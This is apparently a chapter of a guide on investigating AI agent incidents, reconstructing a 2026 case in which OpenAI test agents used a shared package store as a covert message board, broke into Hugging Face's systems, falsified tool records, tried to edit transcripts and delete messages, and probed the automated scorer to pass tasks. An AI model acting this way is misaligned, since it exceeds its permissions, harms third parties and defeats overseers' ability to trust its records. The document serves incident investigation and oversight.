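The retailer's staff can trace the lamp refund by hand because they need only a few records, but reading all 5,400 sessions since the planted email would take one person months. In July 2026 investigators faced a much larger task: reconstructing what about 1,200 AI agents had done over several days. They used other AI models for much of the reading. This let them finish in time but also introduced errors.

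### The incident and its dates

OpenAI was testing its own agents, which had no customers, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The tests ran in a research environment with some safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that looked for another way to pass began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used. In July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

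The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | An agent in training writes a stray file to Artifactory, and others start to leave and find messages there | None reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the messages and reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
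| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that uses Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory has failed, and responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | None by OpenAI |
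| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI starts to stop the tests that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies connect their investigations |

Even the first of these dates is uncertain. The list of events at the end of OpenAI's report includes a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, 18 days before the first episode in the main text. "First" here means the earliest event in the records that investigators have found so far.

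OpenAI had most of the relevant information before the intrusion. One team had seen the messages in May, and responders on 27 June had linked the message board to ExploitGym. Yet according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The rebuild blocked the route the agents had used, but they had a new board running by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

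Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies found the connection. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also seen the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that the agents used, which made a coincidence very unlikely. A shared credential alone could have been a coincidence, because some of the credentials the agents used were already public.

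The onset date depends on which behavior the investigator means. Agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The cause probably arose earlier, during training. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that contributed to the main model and found that probing of systems outside the task and serious unauthorized communication between agents had both increased over the run.

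The test conditions also mattered. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt it gives to customers, and the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. As with note 412 and the September model, the behavior seems to have required both a particular model and particular conditions.

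### Three reconstructions from different records

Hugging Face, working from outside OpenAI, recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs were on a server elsewhere that the agents had taken over, and Hugging Face matched them to records from its own platform. It published the resulting timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints a summary that gives about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's companion replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

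OpenAI used its internal records and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, produced the third reconstruction. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

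| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from an outside server, and its own platform logs | Infrastructure records, transcripts and training runs | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Amount | About 17,600 actions | Millions of model runs searched | Over 70,000 messages and files |
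| Main gap | Most of what happened inside OpenAI | Few outsiders can check the records | Training, later events and OpenAI's response |

The accounts agree on the course of events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, 44 percent of the total, and traffic on the message board peaked the same day. This match is good evidence because one set of records came from a server outside OpenAI and the other from OpenAI's own store. Agreement between OpenAI and METR is weaker evidence because OpenAI supplied METR's data and METR's work informed OpenAI's report.

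Some differences between the accounts come from what each group counted. Hugging Face's timeline starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on the outside server. OpenAI puts the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to that evening. They also mention a less popular board that started about five hours before the main one, which may explain the difference.

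The disagreement about motive is harder to resolve. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. By their account, within hours of the board's start the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them.

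Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about the agents' motives than Hugging Face does, because they could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion still isn't certain, because the agents did download private benchmark files, and the 700 or so that took part may not all have had the same motive.

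A fourth group, Swarm traces, needed no access because it worked from public web links the agents had left behind. On 25 September, its *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* released more than 80,000 pieces of code and data decoded from those links. Hugging Face told the group that it had not known of this list of links but already had copies of the contents. Anyone can now check part of the other accounts against this evidence, although it shows little of what happened inside OpenAI.

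### Checking whether the records were complete

METR's first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the set's coverage, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and found transcripts for 25 percent. After allowing for matches the test had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set covered about 30 percent of the activity.

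OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time it included every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the board's address. The new set changed the findings, because the researchers had not known until then that some transcripts contained tool records the agents had falsified.

They repeated the sampling test on the larger set:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
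|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six partial matches, the unmatched messages came either after the agent's transcript ended or from a period that was erased when the system reset the agent's container. A separate estimate put the loss from such resets at 3 to 4 percent of activity. Wijk and colleagues concluded from this that their transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board, and that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of it.

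With a sample of 100, finding 93 exact matches means the true share could be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent, and finding 99 authors means that share could be as low as about 95 percent. The test started from messages on the main board, so it couldn't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. Scans of the transcripts suggested that such communication was a small minority.

Even a complete copy of the board could reflect tampering. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the final days. A published digest of the board, like those Agent Flight Recorder produces, would have shown whether anyone had changed it.

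The retailer can run the same sampling test by drawing 100 refunds from the payment company's ledger and looking for the tool call behind each one.

### Rebuilding missing times

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the steps in between. OpenAI told the researchers it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent made a discovery and which ones copied it.

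The agents had sometimes seen a clock, for example when a command printed the date. The researchers used these moments as fixed points and spread the other steps evenly between them. If an agent saw the time at steps *a* and *b*, the estimated time of a step *k* between them is

*t*(*k*) = *t*(*a*) + [*t*(*b*) − *t*(*a*)] × (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 40 and 14:10 at step 60. The formula places step 50 at 14:05. But if step 41 was a command that ran for nine minutes, step 50 happened at about 14:09.

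To measure such errors, the researchers hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbors and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test understates the errors, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden one usually had close neighbors.

They therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten times taken from a clock an agent had seen were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Twenty actions are too few to show how often large errors occur, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be hours off.

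These times are accurate enough to plot activity by the hour, but often too rough to show which of two agents acted first. In one case, an agent appeared to have falsified a record before the message board existed. The researchers suspected a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a false detection, and did not rely on that case.

### Why people could not read it all

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, the full set would be about 3.9 billion tokens, or roughly 2.9 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read them. On the last visit, OpenAI let the researchers process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for a model to read everything once in about ten minutes.

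The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of this work, often with one copy of the model directing many others. They ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript.

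Hugging Face also used AI models, first to notice the intrusion and then to read the log. The company estimates in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the real attack commands that filled the log. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. An investigator should therefore test a model on this kind of material before an incident.

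### What the AI readers got wrong

The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three researchers could check. Wijk and colleagues describe several errors that they caught, some of them late:

- While preparing an early chart, a reader missed a large amount of data.
- Another reader described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
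- A search for falsified tool records found 96 transcripts but missed at least one agent known to have falsified some.
- One reader could not reliably tell attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the researchers merged the two categories.

Results also depended on the wording of the question. A strict search found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches put the figure at around 50 percent. Quoting either number without its definition could badly mislead a reader.

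More subtly, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as a harmless diagnostic, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI reader review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behavior sound too serious, since other agents had approved it. This slant would make the agents look better than they were, and correcting individual facts wouldn't remove it.

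Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records added another risk, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they doubt they would have detected any. Hugging Face avoided this risk by using another developer's model, although it chose that model for other reasons.

Despite these errors, the researchers think the work would have been impossible in six days without AI, which is hard to dispute given the amount of text. But their findings are not equally reliable. They tested the number of missing transcripts directly, whereas their statement that agents rarely tried to hide from humans rests on searches by a model that had already missed other deception. Finding few such attempts is therefore weak evidence that there were few.

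### Scope and independence

OpenAI controlled the conditions of METR's investigation into it. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. METR's July 2026 proposal for such investigations had included the first two of these topics.

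The researchers could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, so they could not use replay to test why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR accepted the API credits but no payment.

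Researchers who need a company's invitation may be reluctant to criticize it, a concern Wijk and colleagues address in their report. They write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

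The way the investigation unfolded gives some reason to trust the outside investigators. After they reported that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI gave them far more, and the larger set produced less flattering findings. However, readers can't check most of these findings because the transcripts remain private. The investigators had also agreed not to ask certain questions, and their independence is of little help on those. For the events of May and June, the public has only OpenAI's account.

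Legal responsibility was also outside METR's scope. Schneier asked why nobody was bringing charges against OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A commenter on his blog answered that intent would be hard to prove and the case looked more like recklessness. An account of who knew about the message board in May and June would be directly relevant to that question, but METR had no mandate to produce one.

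### Correct answers without support

An AI reader can also give a correct answer that its records don't support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Before acting, each agent had to list the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3".

In one case an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. The agent's note cited "in-3", which a separate table identified as the bill. Without that table, an investigator could reasonably guess that "in-3" meant the bill, because the bill contains the account number, but nothing else in the records connects the label to the bill.

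The researchers defined the right answer exactly. Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the account number, *B* the set of labels the agent cited, and *m*(*b*) the record that the table gives for label *b*. The records that both contain the number and appear in the agent's citation are

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* in *B*}

Without the table, *m* is unknown, so an honest reader has to answer that the evidence is insufficient unless *H* is empty or the agent cited nothing.

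Yun and colleagues built 64 cases from 13 banking tasks and gave them to two models, with and without the table. In 28 of the cases, the answer depended on the table.

| Reader | Table | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Missing | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Present | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
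| GPT-5.6 Luna | Missing | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Present | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong in different ways. Without the table, Sonnet still found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat the record that contained the value as the one the agent had cited.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss this problem. Across all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers matched the full record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it, but the number of answers that the visible evidence justified rose from 26 to 49. Asking a second model would not have helped much either, since both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

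A short program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer every time, including "insufficient evidence" in the 28 cases without a table. An investigator doesn't need a language model to answer a question this precise.

The study is small, and all of its cases come from one simulated bank. Both models ran with reasoning off and answered each case once, so current models with reasoning on may guess less often. But if two customers had sent the retailer emails with the word "pre-approved", even a better model that picked one without a record of the note's source would sometimes accuse the wrong person, and its answer would sound just as confident.

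In METR's sampling test, the search found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. For some of the others, it relied on clues such as the agent's name, and Wijk and colleagues counted those separately.

### Checking an AI reader's finding

Suppose the retailer's staff ask a model to read the logs, and it reports that the agent paid the lamp refund because of a false approval in a customer's email. The staff can check this explanation in eight steps.

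1. Keep the reader away from live systems, in case the logs contain planted instructions. Give it copies of the records and no tools that can change anything.
2. Split the finding into separate claims. Here they are that note 412 was in the context, that it came from the email, that the email arrived before the refund, and that the note caused the payment. No reader can establish the last claim from the logs, so it goes to replay.
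3. Require a record number and an exact quotation for each claim, and offer "the records do not settle this" as an acceptable answer.
4. Have a program confirm that each record exists, contains the quoted words and is earlier than the refund.
5. Check the links separately from the contents. The memory journal connects note 412 to the email, whereas similar wording alone would make the email only a probable source.
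6. Have a person read the original passages and the text around them, instead of the model's summary. Start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, such as the absence of any staff approval.
7. Estimate what the reader missed. Suppose it searched all 5,400 sessions for other false approvals and found nine. Staff could read 150 of the remaining sessions at random. If they found none, they could be 95 percent confident that the reader had missed fewer than 2 percent, which could still mean about 100 sessions. For something this rare, it is better to add invented approvals to copies of 40 sessions and see how many the reader finds. If it finds 36, it has probably missed about one real case, provided the invented ones were as hard to spot.
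8. Give the same records to a model from another developer. If the two disagree, a person should look again, but agreement doesn't replace steps 4 to 6. File the finding with its status, the model version, the prompt and a list of the records supplied, so that staff can repeat the check if more records turn up.
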